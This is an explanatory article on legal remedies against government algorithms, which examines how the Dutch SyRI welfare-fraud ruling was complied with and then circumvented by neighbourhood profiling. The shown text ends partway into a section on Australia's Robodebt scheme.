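# Court remedies against government algorithms, and whether they held

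## What a court can order, and how to tell whether the order held

Governments use software to detect welfare fraud, raise debts, place teachers in schools, set hours of home care and pick out faces in a crowd. A government algorithm is a program that a public body uses to make or prepare decisions about people, whether it applies a fixed rule, a statistical model or a model that has learned patterns from data. Since the mid-2010s, people in several countries have challenged such programs in court, and some have won. What they gained depended on the remedy, which is what the court ordered. A court may forbid a program or only state that it was unlawful, and people who have already lost money may need a separate claim to get it back.

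In a judgment, the judges explain who is right and why (the reasoning) and state what must happen (the operative part, usually the closing lines). English courts put the operative part in a separate document, the order. The Judiciary of England and Wales says in its *Admin Court Judicial Review Guide* (2022) that only the order has legal effects and can be enforced. Press accounts tend to confuse the two, as many did with SyRI, a Dutch welfare-fraud system, where the court ordered less than the headlines suggested.

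### Judicial review, damages claims and class actions

The usual way to challenge a public body is judicial review, in which a court tests whether the body acted lawfully. LexisNexis' *Judicial review principles* quotes the English rule, which covers the lawfulness of an enactment and of "a decision, action or failure to act" in a public function. The court checks whether the body had the power it used, followed the required procedure and respected people's rights, but not whether its decision was wise. A body that loses because it skipped a consultation can therefore hold the consultation and make the same decision again.

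English judges can refuse a remedy even when the claimant proves unlawfulness, for instance where the legal error made no difference to the decision. They must refuse if the outcome for the claimant would very likely have been much the same without the unlawful conduct, unless there is an exceptional public interest in granting one.

In a claim for damages, the claimant asks for money to cover a loss and has to show a wrong for which the law gives compensation. Proving that a public body acted unlawfully is often not enough. In a class action, one person or a few sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the result binds the whole group. The group may ask for money, an order that changes a policy, or both.

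### The remedies

A declaration is a court's binding statement of the legal position. It doesn't order anyone to act, so it can't be enforced directly, and ignoring it is not contempt of court. British governments nonetheless treat declarations as something they must obey, and in *Craig v HM Advocate* (2022) the UK Supreme Court gave this expectation as the reason judges usually refrain from coercive orders against ministers. In *Craig*, the government had not met that expectation. A Scottish court declared in December 2018 that the government was acting unlawfully by not bringing certain protections against extradition into force, as UKSC Blog's *Craig v Her Majesty's Advocate* (2022) recounts. The government still did not bring them into force, and an extradition case against a Mr Craig went ahead without them. The Supreme Court held that the proceedings had breached Craig's rights. A declaration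 can therefore have legal consequences later, when someone relies on it in another case. *Recent developments on declaratory relief in Public Law* (Tan, 2022) discusses *Craig* alongside a second recent case in which a public authority failed to give effect to a declaration.

Annulment cancels an administrative decision. In England it is called a quashing order, and the law then treats the decision as if it had never had any force. It needs little enforcement, since the authority can no longer rely on the decision. The matter usually goes back to the same authority, which must decide again in line with the judgment. In English claims begun since 14 July 2022, a judge may also postpone the cancellation or limit its effect on the past. Postponement is meant for cases where stopping abruptly would itself do harm, and the High Court used it in a 2023 case against Kent County Council. American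 courts face a similar choice between vacatur, which sets the decision aside, and a remand that sends it back for reconsideration. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a paper on American remedies for unlawful government AI, warns that vacatur may be impractical or harmful where an agency has used AI to decide cases at scale. British courts cannot annul an Act of Parliament. If an Act conflicts with human rights, they can make a declaration of incompatibility, which informs Parliament of the conflict and leaves the Act in force.

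A court can issue an injunction ordering a public body to do something or stop doing it, with penalties for disobedience. If the body disobeys, the claimant can return to court. English law has similar remedies called mandatory and prohibiting orders. Judges are wary of making mandatory orders. Chambers' *Public and Administrative Law 2025* (2025) cites a 2023 Supreme Court case against the London borough of Croydon for the point that a court may refuse to make one because of its impact on the authority's decision-making and administration.

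Cases take months or years, and an interim order preserves the status quo until the court decides. It can suspend a program or keep a benefit being paid before the court has found the program unlawful. The party it protects can enforce it like a final injunction, but it lapses when the case ends, so a suspension reported as a victory may be only temporary.

A disclosure order compels a party to hand over information such as source code, a formula, test results or the data behind a score. Sometimes claimants sue only to get this information, but more often they need it to prove something else, and the supplier objects that it is a trade secret. Teachers in Houston, Texas, faced that objection when they tried to examine the software that rated their performance. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes a compromise in which the agency submits the material confidentially to the court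 and, where appropriate, to the claimants' experts. Such an order lets the claimants' side test the program, but the public learns little about it.

The most demanding remedy is an order to redesign a system under the court's supervision. The judge sets deadlines, requires progress reports and may appoint an outside monitor. Parrillo (2018), in *The Endgame of Administrative Law*, examined thousands of American opinions along with court filings, and found that orders to act cause more trouble than orders to stop. The agency asks for more time, and the judge cannot easily tell a real shortage of staff from reluctance. In one case a judge spent six years modifying and clarifying orders before the US health department gave patients clearer notices when it denied them Medicare benefits. Vague wording can also delay compliance. An order for "prompt rulemaking" on a wildlife question, with a status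 report every 60 days, produced nothing for almost 13 months, after which the court imposed fixed dates. In a later essay on such cases, Parrillo (2019) identified the central problem as the judge's lack of information about why the agency was falling short.

Compensation pays people for what they lost. Claimants in English judicial review have no general right to it. They must also be seeking another remedy and must identify a separate legal ground for the money, such as the repayment of sums the state demanded unlawfully. A person with a money award can pursue it as a debt, though many legal systems do not allow creditors to seize state property.

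Finally, the parties may settle and ask the court to turn their terms into a consent order. The agreed draft has no force as an order until a judge approves it, after which either side can enforce it. The terms can go further than a judge would have ordered without an agreement, for example by promising both a new system and payments. But a settlement seldom includes a ruling that the government broke the law, since English courts, for example, generally do not grant declarations by consent.

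### Standing, mootness and contempt

Standing is the right to bring a case. In England, a claimant needs a sufficient interest in the matter, while in an American federal court a claimant needs a concrete injury that a ruling could remedy. This can be an obstacle in cases about software, because people can't challenge a score they don't know about. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of 40 campaigns against particular systems, concludes that this ignorance made abandonment take longer. Where the law lets associations sue, they can bring some of the cases that individuals don't know to bring.

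A case becomes moot when nothing remains for the court to decide, typically because the defendant has withdrawn the decision. English judges may refuse a remedy that would serve "no useful practical purpose", and they generally decline to make declarations on hypothetical questions. A government that expects to lose can therefore cancel one claimant's debt and avoid a ruling that would have helped thousands of others. American courts resist this to some extent by requiring a defendant who has voluntarily stopped the challenged conduct to show that it is unlikely to resume. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) lists such exceptions for individual plaintiffs among the tactics seen in 43 disputes over AI systems.

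Contempt of court means disobeying a court's order. Civil contempt aims to force compliance, through fines or through detention that lasts until the person obeys. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience. In the United States, the president can pardon criminal contempt, as The New Republic's *Judges Have One Defense Against Trump They (Mostly) Haven’t Used Yet* points out. British courts first held a minister in contempt in *M v Home Office*, after the Home Secretary, Kenneth Baker, did not comply with an injunction concerning an asylum seeker from Zaire. In 1993, the House of Lords upheld the finding but applied it to the office of Home Secretary instead of to Baker personally.

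Contempt penalties are rarely enforced against governments. Parrillo (2018) found that American judges do hold federal agencies in contempt, but that higher courts block the fines and imprisonment in all but a few minor instances. Parrillo argues that a contempt finding still has some deterrent effect because it shames officials. Later events have cast doubt on that account. *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Thanawala, 2026) reports an Associated Press review that found 31 lawsuits over policy in which district judges ruled that the second Trump administration was violating an order. These were about one in eight of the suits in which courts had at least temporarily blocked the administration's actions. Officials eventually backed down in about a third of the 31. In 15 of them, a higher court allowed the underlying policy, limited the judge's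 efforts to address the non-compliance, or did both.

A court can also use contempt to repair a breach of its orders. Lotz (2026) reports in *Trump-appointed judge again holds admin in contempt over deportation* that in September 2026 a federal judge held the government in contempt for deporting a 19-year-old asylum seeker in violation of three court orders, and told it to bring him back. The man belonged to a class that had already settled with the government. It was the second contempt finding in that litigation.

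### Four questions to ask of every case

"The claimants won" can describe very different results. Four questions pull them apart.

1. Was the order carried out? This is compliance with the order: the defendant did what the operative part required, no more and no less. The evidence is patchy even for the United States, where, as Lawfare explains, the courts' filing system has no code for violated orders and judges use no standard terms for them. Pi and colleagues treat implementation as a stage of its own, which needs monitoring and pressure after the win. If the court made only a declaration, the question becomes whether the government brought its conduct into line with the law as declared.

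2. Did the practice end, or only the named system? The practice has ended when the conduct that the court held unlawful has stopped, under any name or legal basis. Switching off one program proves little if staff go on making the same decisions in the same way.

3. Were the people already harmed put right? That may mean money, a fresh decision or a corrected record. It cannot be assumed. In most of the cases in *The Fall of an Algorithm* where an organisation dropped a system already in use, it did not reconsider the decisions it had made with it, and most owners paid nothing.

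4. Did the result survive new legislation and successor systems? A successor system is a later system or law that serves the same purpose as the one the court struck down. It need not be unlawful. If a program failed in court for want of a legal basis, a legislature can supply one, and the new version may have safeguards that the old one lacked.

An invented example shows how an agency can comply fully with a court order and still continue the practice that led to it. A city's housing office uses a program called RentCheck to score tenants for fraud risk, and stops the rent subsidy of anyone with a high score without a hearing. A court forbids the office to use RentCheck. The office switches it off within a week, so it has complied fully, and a newspaper could accurately report that the court shut RentCheck down. But the office's clerks copy the scoring rule into a spreadsheet and go on stopping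 subsidies without a hearing. The 600 tenants who had already lost their subsidies get nothing, because the order dealt only with future use. A year later the council passes a by-law that permits automated scoring, and the office buys a new program to do the same job.

### Why cause is hard to establish

If a government drops a program after a judgment, the judgment may not be the reason. A government may also drop a program because of press coverage, an approaching election, a supplier's price or the discovery that the program does not work.

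*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) examined 61 government systems in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand that public bodies had paused or cancelled. The researchers recorded every factor that seemed to have influenced each decision. Doubts inside government about effectiveness came up in 31 cases, criticism or protest by civil society in 26, critical media investigation in 24 and legal action in 19. They recorded 147 factors in all, about 2.4 per system, but the count doesn't show which were decisive. The sample is also incomplete, because the researchers found cases through experts and keyword searches, which favour disputes that had already drawn attention.

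Few of the organisations in *The Fall of an Algorithm* publicly explained why they abandoned a system, and those that did could leave out cost or internal pressure. The effect of litigation is also hard to isolate, because the endings that came through courts and regulators took far longer than the rest, often years. In that time ministers change, contracts expire and newspapers publish their own investigations, any of which could also help end a system.

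Timing can help show whether a court order ended a program. If officials kept the program running through years of criticism and stopped it the week after an injunction, the injunction is the likely cause. If they had already announced its replacement, the court probably changed the date at most. Another useful comparison is with authorities that used the same software but were not parties to the case. If they dropped it too, either the ruling had influence beyond its terms or something else led them to stop. In England, the government withdrew the 2020 exam grades before any court had ruled, so no judgment caused the withdrawal, though the lawsuits, which had barely begun, may have contributed.

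## The Dutch welfare-fraud system SyRI

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie ("system risk indication"), was a system the Dutch government used to look for benefit, allowance and tax fraud and breaches of labour law. Public bodies combined files they already held on residents, and software checked the combined data against a set of risk indicators. On 5 February 2020, a court in The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The state did not appeal, but related projects in poor neighbourhoods continued for years.

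According to The Hague District Court's judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the method predated the law and grew out of a 2003 agreement between several public bodies to investigate fraud together through "intervention teams". A National Intervention Teams Steering Group (LSI in Dutch) oversaw the teams. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment chaired the group, and its members included the tax authority, the benefits agencies, the municipalities and the police. In 2005 a project called Waterproof compared the water consumption of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities with records of their living situation. After the data protection authority criticised the project, investigators moved the linking of files into a closed environment they called the "black box", which they used until 2010. The LSI ran 160 projects between 2008 and 2014,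 and 22 of them used SyRI or one of its precursors.

Parliament gave SyRI a legal basis from January 2014 in Section 65 of the SUWI Act, which governs the agencies for work and income. Chapter 5a of the SUWI Decree set out the details. Agencies launched only five SyRI projects under these rules, including two in Rotterdam, one in Capelle aan den IJssel and one in Haarlem.

### How a SyRI project worked

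A project began when two or more authorised bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, asked the Minister of Social Affairs to apply SyRI. Their request had to state the purpose, the data each would supply, and the risk model they wanted to use. The LSI advised the minister, who announced the start in the Government Gazette if the request met the conditions. The decree allowed 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts and benefits.

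The participants sent their files to the Benefits Intelligence Agency, a foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities. The agency pseudonymised the files by replacing names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes, and kept a separate key for reversing this. It then linked the files and ran them against the risk model.

The model consisted of indicators, links between them and a cut-off point. An indicator was a piece of information that made some circumstance plausible. For example, a person might receive social assistance as a single householder but a healthcare allowance as a married one, or might rent several lock-up garages and register several vehicles within a short time. Each indicator was worth points, and rarer ones were worth more. Cases that scored below the cut-off went no further, and the rest became potential hits.

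The agency used the key to restore the identities of the potential hits and passed the data to the ministry. It had to destroy its own project files within four weeks. An analysis unit at the Social Affairs and Employment Inspectorate then checked the cases by hand for false positives and decided which deserved investigation. The minister issued a risk report on those cases to the participating bodies.

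A risk report did not prove fraud, and an authority could not base a sanction on it alone. But the report could stay in a register for two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask to see it. Nobody had to tell the person it concerned. Residents who knew that a project had taken place could ask whether the register held a report about them, but others found out only if an investigation followed.

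### Why the legislation breached Article 8

Four organisations brought the successful case: the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists (NJCM), the civil rights platform Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten, the foundation Privacy First and an association of psychotherapy practices. The trade union confederation FNV joined them, with support from the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. A state may interfere with that right only if the law provides for it and it is necessary in a democratic society for a listed aim, such as the country's economic wellbeing. The interference must also be proportionate, meaning that the legislation strikes a fair balance between its aim and the intrusion.

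The judges ruled against the state because SyRI's safeguards were inadequate, but they accepted much of its case. They agreed that fraud threatened support for social security, citing uncontested estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and €500 million to €1 billion in welfare fraud. They thought the government should use new ways of linking and analysing data. They also rejected the argument that the lack of results from SyRI projects made the system unnecessary, because Article 8 did not require the state to prove effectiveness beforehand.

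Secrecy was the main problem. The state refused to reveal the risk model or the indicators, arguing that people would adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. The court therefore could not establish even what kind of program SyRI was. The state described a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, while the Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, had associated SyRI with self-learning systems. The judges assumed in the state's favour that SyRI did not yet use such techniques, but noted that the legislation allowed them.

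The judges gave several reasons why the secrecy mattered. A person named in a risk report could hardly contest it without knowing what had triggered it. Someone whose data had passed through SyRI without a hit could not check whether the processing was justified. The inspectorate said it had validated the model, but neither the legislation nor the evidence in the case allowed anyone to verify this.

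The secrecy also made it impossible to judge the risk of discrimination. The state confirmed at the hearing that it had applied SyRI only in so-called problem districts, which the court did not consider disproportionate in itself. The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated, but it found that the program could inadvertently make links based on low income or an immigrant background, and that the legislation did not show whether anything adequately prevented this. The inspectorate's manual check was not enough, because the way it made its final selection was also secret.

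A second group of objections concerned data minimisation, the principle that an authority should process no more personal data than its purpose requires. The judges found it hard to imagine a type of personal data that fell outside the 17 categories. Each participant decided whether its own files were necessary, but no independent body reviewed the combined set beforehand. The LSI's advice did not bind the minister, and it came from organisations with an interest in catching fraud. The state had assessed the privacy effects of the legislation as a whole once, before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applied, but had not assessed the individual projects.

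A legislature could repair these faults. The Hague District Court wrote that the safeguards fell short without insight into the model "or at least without further legal safeguards to compensate" for that lack of insight. A new law might therefore keep some of the model secret if, for instance, an independent body inspected it. The court did not decide whether SyRI breached particular articles of the GDPR, including the ban on certain fully automated decisions.

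### What the court ordered

The court ruled that Section 65 of the SUWI Act and Chapter 5a of the SUWI Decree have no binding effect with respect to the four organisations and those whose interests they represent. It ordered the state to pay €3,250.51 in costs and dismissed nearly all other claims.

Unlike British judges, Dutch judges can deprive a statute of effect, because the constitution forbids them to apply one that conflicts with treaty provisions binding on everyone. The ruling formally covered only the claimants and the people they represent. But Privacy First's articles of association committed it to defending the privacy of all Dutch citizens, so the state could hardly have kept using SyRI on anyone else.

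| What the claimants asked for | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deprive Section 65 and Chapter 5a of effect | Granted | Too few safeguards for private life |
| Deprive Section 64, the general data-sharing power, of effect | Refused | Not contrary to Article 8 when viewed separately |
| Disclose the risk models used in two projects | Refused | Claimants could use a separate administrative procedure, and the finding of unlawfulness did not create a duty to disclose |
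| Destroy all data collected for SyRI and prove it | Refused | Too general, and dependent on individual circumstances |
| Forbid the state to process personal data in SyRI | Not assessed | The court read it as a claim by two individuals whose case was inadmissible |

The two individuals were writers who worried that SyRI might process their data. They could not show a concrete link between SyRI and their lives, and the court held that a theoretical possibility was not enough. The program's secrecy made such a link very hard to prove. The case could continue because Dutch law also lets organisations sue in the general interest.

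Because the court refused to order disclosure, the claimants won without learning how the model worked. The people SyRI had issued risk reports on did not get to see the indicators or have their data deleted, and the organisations had not asked for compensation. Campaigners in Spain later obtained an order to disclose the source code of a different government program, which decided who received an electricity discount.

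The Hague District Court took away the legal basis for SyRI. Some reports said that it had "ordered a halt" to the system, but the court's own press release used "halt" only to describe what the claimants wanted. The difference had little practical effect on SyRI itself, because the minister could not lawfully run it without a legal basis. It had a large effect on related practices, because the court issued no injunction against profiling neighbourhoods or linking files, and Section 64 still allowed the same public bodies to exchange data to fight fraud.

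### Neighbourhood projects after the ruling

The state stopped using SyRI after the ruling, so it complied with the order. The LSI, however, continued its neighbourhood projects under Section 64.

The wider public learned of this in 2022 from the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch programme Argos. When reporters asked the city of Utrecht whether it used algorithms to predict welfare fraud, the city said it did so only in Overvecht, a low-income neighbourhood. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction*, documents then showed that national benefits, tax and employment agencies were also involved, and that the LSI had singled out dozens of low-income neighbourhoods in the same way. The listed risk indicators included a partner living abroad and, for single mothers, giving birth while on benefits. Participants also analysed age, gender, water and electricity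 use, vehicles, bank accounts and debts. In Zaandam, where the target was an apartment building, a mother of three said that inspectors had searched the family's laundry and warned that she could lose her benefits if she did not cooperate.

Tijmen Wisman chaired Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten, one of the winning claimants. He told the reporters that after the ruling "these practices simply continued". The headline summary made the stronger claim that SyRI had resurfaced "despite ban".

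In January 2023, two ministers answered questions from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Their letter, *Brief van de Minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (Tweede Kamer, 2023), describes a procedure that differed from SyRI in several respects. The association of municipalities first analysed a neighbourhood using public sources, such as official statistics, and asked the other partners whether they were interested in it. The municipal executive then proposed a project, and a regional platform of the participating bodies approved it.

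Each partner then searched its own files, by its own criteria, for what the LSI called signals. A signal was usually an address and a suspicion that someone there was breaking a rule, based for instance on unusual water consumption or the number of people registered there. Partners uploaded their signals to separate folders in a secure system, where they could not see one another's files. A municipal project leader listed the addresses that interested at least two partners. Officials met to discuss these addresses, dropped suspicions that were out of date, and decided who would investigate and how. They could visit a home only with the resident's consent. If fewer than two partners were still interested in an address, the joint procedure for it ended.

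The ministers said that SyRI had combined the participants' data to find suspicious cases, whereas under Section 64 each participant contributed cases it already suspected. They described the discussion of these cases as human work, not an automated process.

The officials may have used no algorithm in their discussions, but a statistical score had helped select some of the addresses they discussed. Dienst Toeslagen, the agency that pays income-related allowances, chose addresses for LSI projects partly by using scores from a risk classification model. It did so until mid-July 2020, five months after the SyRI judgment.

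Lighthouse Reports confirmed that it was the same algorithm as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. The accusations were based partly on a machine-learning model that, according to the newsroom, illegally treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. More than 20,000 parents suffered harm ranging from bankruptcy to trauma, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

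The number of those parents who also became targets of LSI projects is unknown. The Tweede Kamer letter acknowledges that some residents investigated in LSI projects may later have been recognised as victims of the scandal. The ministers found no sign that the agency had selected the parents as a group. Investigators also found no evidence that the tax authority gave lists from its fraud blacklist to the LSI, but the ministers could not rule out that it had passed on information about individuals.

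### How the neighbourhood projects ended

The LSI lost its partners' data in stages. The tax authority and Dienst Toeslagen stayed out of new projects from July 2021, because the finance ministry's data protection officer wanted a justification for the data sharing as a whole, not just for each project. The other partners continued to take part.

On 20 November 2023, the ministers told parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Ministers van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2023) that the partners would start no new neighbourhood projects while they worked on a new joint privacy assessment. Projects already under way would continue, as would projects aimed at a theme or an industry, such as cleaning or restaurants. In a February 2024 follow-up, *Digital profiling of Dutch low income, minority neighbourhoods spirals* (2024), Lighthouse Reports wrote that the government had announced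 a halt to all neighbourhood projects aimed at benefits fraud, which was more than the ministers had promised.

After the press reports, the ministry commissioned a review, which was finished in June 2024. Pro Facto, working with the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners, studied four projects in detail and interviewed participants and outside experts. Pro Facto's *Privacy en non-discriminatie bij samenwerking in de Landelijke Stuurgroep Interventieteams* (2024) reports considerable attention to privacy. The national agencies tested their indicators statistically and checked them for bias, and since December 2023 the partners had agreed to use only up-to-date indicators that a data protection officer had approved. Municipalities, most of which took part only once or a few times, had no standard procedure for LSI projects.

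The findings on discrimination were worse. The LSI had no procedural safeguards specifically against it. Officials knew of the risk but had not written working instructions to address it. Nobody monitored whether a seemingly neutral criterion, such as a postcode, caused some groups to be over-represented among the signals. The partners also could not see how the others selected the people whose data they shared, even though they were jointly responsible for complying with privacy law.

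The minister sent these conclusions to parliament in November 2024. By then, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2024), the remaining neighbourhood projects had finished. The LSI would not start new ones until it had dealt with the recommendations on privacy and discrimination.

The pause became permanent in 2025. The Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid's *Nota Kamerbrief vernieuwde koers en nieuwe naam LSN* (2025), a memo from May, explains that officials had drafted the privacy assessment for neighbourhood projects but that too few partners still supported the approach. They had reconsidered whether fighting abuse had to happen in neighbourhoods at all, and decided to drop the neighbourhood projects. The LSI also took a new name, roughly the National Partnership for Compliance with the Social System and Labour Laws, or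 LSN. The minister told the Tweede Kamer in a 2025 letter that the old name had given people the wrong associations.

The partnership survived and still intended to carry out joint enforcement. An earlier memo, from February 2025, gives priority to four themes: labour migration, false self-employment, the platform economy and misuse of digital services. Themed projects had always existed, but as a small minority. The memos record a plan to expand them and the end of another kind of project. The partners would start projects again only once the safeguards were in order and a privacy assessment for themed work was complete, which they hoped would happen during 2025.

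The judgment contributed little to this directly. The neighbourhood projects continued for more than three and a half years after it, and the partners stopped starting new ones only after the press investigation, questions in parliament and a critical evaluation of the partnership. According to the May memo, it was the neighbourhood approach that had led to media attention and parliamentary questions. The judgment may still have helped indirectly by giving journalists and members of parliament a standard for assessing the projects.

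### Were they SyRI under another name?

Intervention teams were working without SyRI long before the 2020 judgment. Of the 160 projects that the LSI ran between 2008 and 2014, 138 used neither SyRI nor a precursor. The court removed one tool from this programme, which continued without it. The claim that SyRI "resurfaced" therefore gets the order of events wrong, because officials already had this method and did not need to invent it to get round the judgment.

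The projects were also narrower than SyRI in ways relevant to the court's reasoning. The partners exchanged suspicions about particular addresses and followed up jointly only where more than one had an interest. No single program searched a combined file on everyone in a neighbourhood. The partners also filled in a privacy assessment for each project, which the state had failed to do for SyRI. The court had upheld Section 64 and found its purposes specific enough. It had also distinguished SyRI from earlier Dutch cases in which judges allowed authorities to use risk profiles based on objective criteria and limited data. The ministers could reasonably argue that their procedure was closer to those cases.

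But the court had upheld only the text of Section 64 and had not examined how the LSI used it. A lawful power to share data does not make every use of it lawful, and several of the objections to SyRI also applied to the later projects. These projects still concentrated on poor districts. If the partners could not see one another's selection criteria, residents were even less likely to see them. The regional platform that approved a project consisted of the participating organisations, so there was still no independent check beforehand. The court had found that indirect discrimination could not be ruled out, and four years later Pro Facto found that nobody was systematically checking for it.

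The evidence only partly supports each side's account. The projects were not a renamed SyRI, and the 2020 judgment did not make them unlawful. But the government gave up the software while keeping much of what had made SyRI objectionable. The use of Dienst Toeslagen's risk score until July 2020 comes closest to a real continuation. The state obeyed the order, but the secretive profiling of poor neighbourhoods only partly ended. Only a second lawsuit, against the projects themselves, could have established whether they breached Article 8.

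Local profiling also continued after the LSI's neighbourhood projects ended. For its 2024 follow-up, Lighthouse Reports joined regional media in requesting documents from 21 municipalities. They found at least six profiling projects in a single poor neighbourhood of Breda. In Venlo, where a project shared migrant workers' data with government agencies, internal documents described ignoring privacy laws as a "political decision". Some of these schemes had different purposes from SyRI, such as predicting which businesses were involved in crime, and fell entirely outside the 2020 case.

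### The Data Processing by Partnerships Act

While the LSI was winding down its neighbourhood projects, parliament was completing a broader law on data sharing. The Data Processing by Partnerships Act, known in Dutch as the WGS, passed the lower house in December 2020, ten months after the SyRI judgment. The Senate did not approve it until June 2024, and it took effect on 1 March 2025. It gives four existing partnerships a statutory basis for processing personal data jointly:

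- the Financial Expertise Centre, in which financial supervisors, investigators and the tax authority protect the integrity of the financial sector
- iCOV, an information service that maps criminal and unexplained wealth
- the Regional Information and Expertise Centres (RIECs), in which municipalities, police, prosecutors and the tax authority work against organised crime
- the Care and Safety Houses, in which care providers, municipalities and the justice authorities discuss people with complex problems who may be a danger to themselves or others.

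Opponents, including organisations that had brought the SyRI case, called the bill "Super SyRI". They argued that it allowed more bodies to combine more sensitive information for vaguer purposes. The police and prosecutors, who could request risk reports but not supply data under the SyRI legislation, are full participants under the new act, and some partnerships also involve private organisations. Critics feared that all these bodies would pass suspicions to one another and that people would struggle to trace the source of a damaging entry. The Dutch data protection authority shared enough of these concerns to advise the Senate in 2021 to reject the bill.

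The government replied that the partnerships already existed. They had been sharing data under a patchwork of agreements and separate laws, which left officials unsure what they could exchange and residents unsure what happened to their data. The government believed this helped criminals, because each authority had only part of the information. The act specifies each partnership's purpose, participants and permitted categories of data. It also requires privacy audits, committees that advise on whether the processing is lawful, and a human check before a partnership passes on the results of automated analysis. The participating public bodies are jointly responsible for the data, and each partnership must give people who want to exercise their privacy rights the same contact point in every case.

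Some of these provisions respond to faults the court found in SyRI, particularly the lack of outside advice and the difficulty people had in tracing their data. Whether they are enough depends on how the partnerships apply them. An advisory committee, for example, may have as little power to stop a project as the LSI had when it advised the minister on SyRI.

The nickname misrepresents the act's purpose. None of the four partnerships exists mainly to detect welfare fraud, and the LSI is not among them. The act did not revive Section 65, so it is not a direct successor to SyRI, though it authorises the same general technique of combining files from many authorities to find people who deserve attention. The LSI may still move closer to these partnerships. According to the February 2025 memo, some LSI members wanted permanent regional teams, modelled on the RIECs, to take up cases of interest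 to several authorities, and the LSI was exploring a pilot in one region.

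## Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt is the popular name for a program the Australian government used from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Its software compared the income people had reported to Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, with their records at the Australian Taxation Office, and calculated debts by spreading their annual income evenly across the year. Unlike the Dutch system SyRI, which flagged people for officials to investigate, Robodebt sent people bills. The government conceded in court that the method had no legal basis. Cancelled debts, refunds and compensation have cost it more than A$2.4 billion. None of the main lawsuits went to trial, so several questions about the government's liability remain undecided.

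Robodebt raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, according to Terry Carney's *Australian Social Services Scandals* (2026). Carney, an emeritus law professor, sat part-time for nearly forty years on the federal tribunal that reviews social security decisions. At its peak, the program raised 20,000 debts a week, about as many as staff had raised in a year before automation. The government renamed it three times, from PAYG Manual Compliance Intervention at the start to Check and Update Past Income at the end.

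### How averaging created false debts

Australia calculates working-age benefits by the fortnight. Recipients report what they earned in each fortnight, and the payment falls as their earnings rise. The tax office's income figures cover longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt divided each total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's income in each one.

Suppose a shop assistant earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and lives on benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. She truthfully reports no income while on benefits. The tax office has a record of her A$26,000 income for the year, which the program spreads evenly over 26 fortnights.

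| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 each | Nothing |
| What the program assumed | A$1,000 each | A$1,000 each |

The program treats her as having failed to report A$1,000 of income in every fortnight she received benefits. At a simplified rate of 50 cents less benefit for each dollar earned, it would calculate an overpayment of A$500 a fortnight and a debt of A$6,500, although she owes nothing.

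Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose income is the same every fortnight. According to Carney, the department's own data showed that fewer than one in ten recipients had such steady incomes. Michigan's unemployment-fraud system made a similar mistake by spreading quarterly earnings over weeks.

The program also shifted the burden of proof to recipients. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, the government sent recipients a letter about a discrepancy and asked them to confirm or update their income by a certain date. If they did not, the program treated the tax data as correct and raised a debt. The government added a penalty if they repaid late, and it could send debt collectors or take their tax refunds. Carney adds that officials designed the scheme to push people towards a website and away from staff, and at one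 stage deliberately left phone numbers and email addresses off the notices.

Under Australian law, the government must establish the debt. The High Court of Australia set out the rule in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026), a later case about a different calculation. A benefit payment becomes a debt only if the legislation expressly makes it one, and before demanding money, officials must reasonably conclude from the information they hold that a debt of that amount exists. A yearly average does not show what a person earned in a particular fortnight. The scheme therefore relied on recipients to disprove its assumption that they had earned the average every fortnight, often with payslips from years earlier. *Evidentiary Burdens and the Recovery of Social Security Debts* (Rudge and O'Donovan, 2026) notes that some former employers had closed, changed hands or kept poor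 records. Parliament had also abolished the six-year time limit on recovering such debts in 2016, so recipients could never safely discard their payslips.

### Tribunal rulings that helped one person at a time

The cheapest way to challenge a debt was to ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to review it. The tribunal could reconsider the facts and replace the department's decision, but only after the department had done its own review. Some members, including Carney, held that averaging could not prove a debt, and their rulings cancelled the applicants' debts. Unlike a court's, a tribunal's reading of the law does not bind the government in other cases, and the department went on averaging other people's income.

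If the department had appealed, the question would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, where hearings and decisions were public. According to Carney, the department avoided appealing for that reason. Other recipients and their lawyers therefore had little chance of learning that the tribunal had rejected the method. The New Daily (2024) reported that Carney told the later Royal Commission about ruling against the government on Robodebt five times and then losing the tribunal post.

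Carney calculates that only one Robodebt in 2,000 reached the tribunal, using a count that Royal Commission staff had to compile by hand because nobody had labelled the cases. With so few reaching it, the department could lose nearly all of these cases with little effect on the program.

### Masterton and Amato

A court ruling would have been harder to ignore than the tribunal decisions. In early 2019 Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought a test case in the Federal Court for Madeleine Masterton, a nurse. The department wiped her debt before judgment, which left the court little to decide. Carney lists early Federal Court test cases and the tribunal decisions among the checks that the government "gamed".

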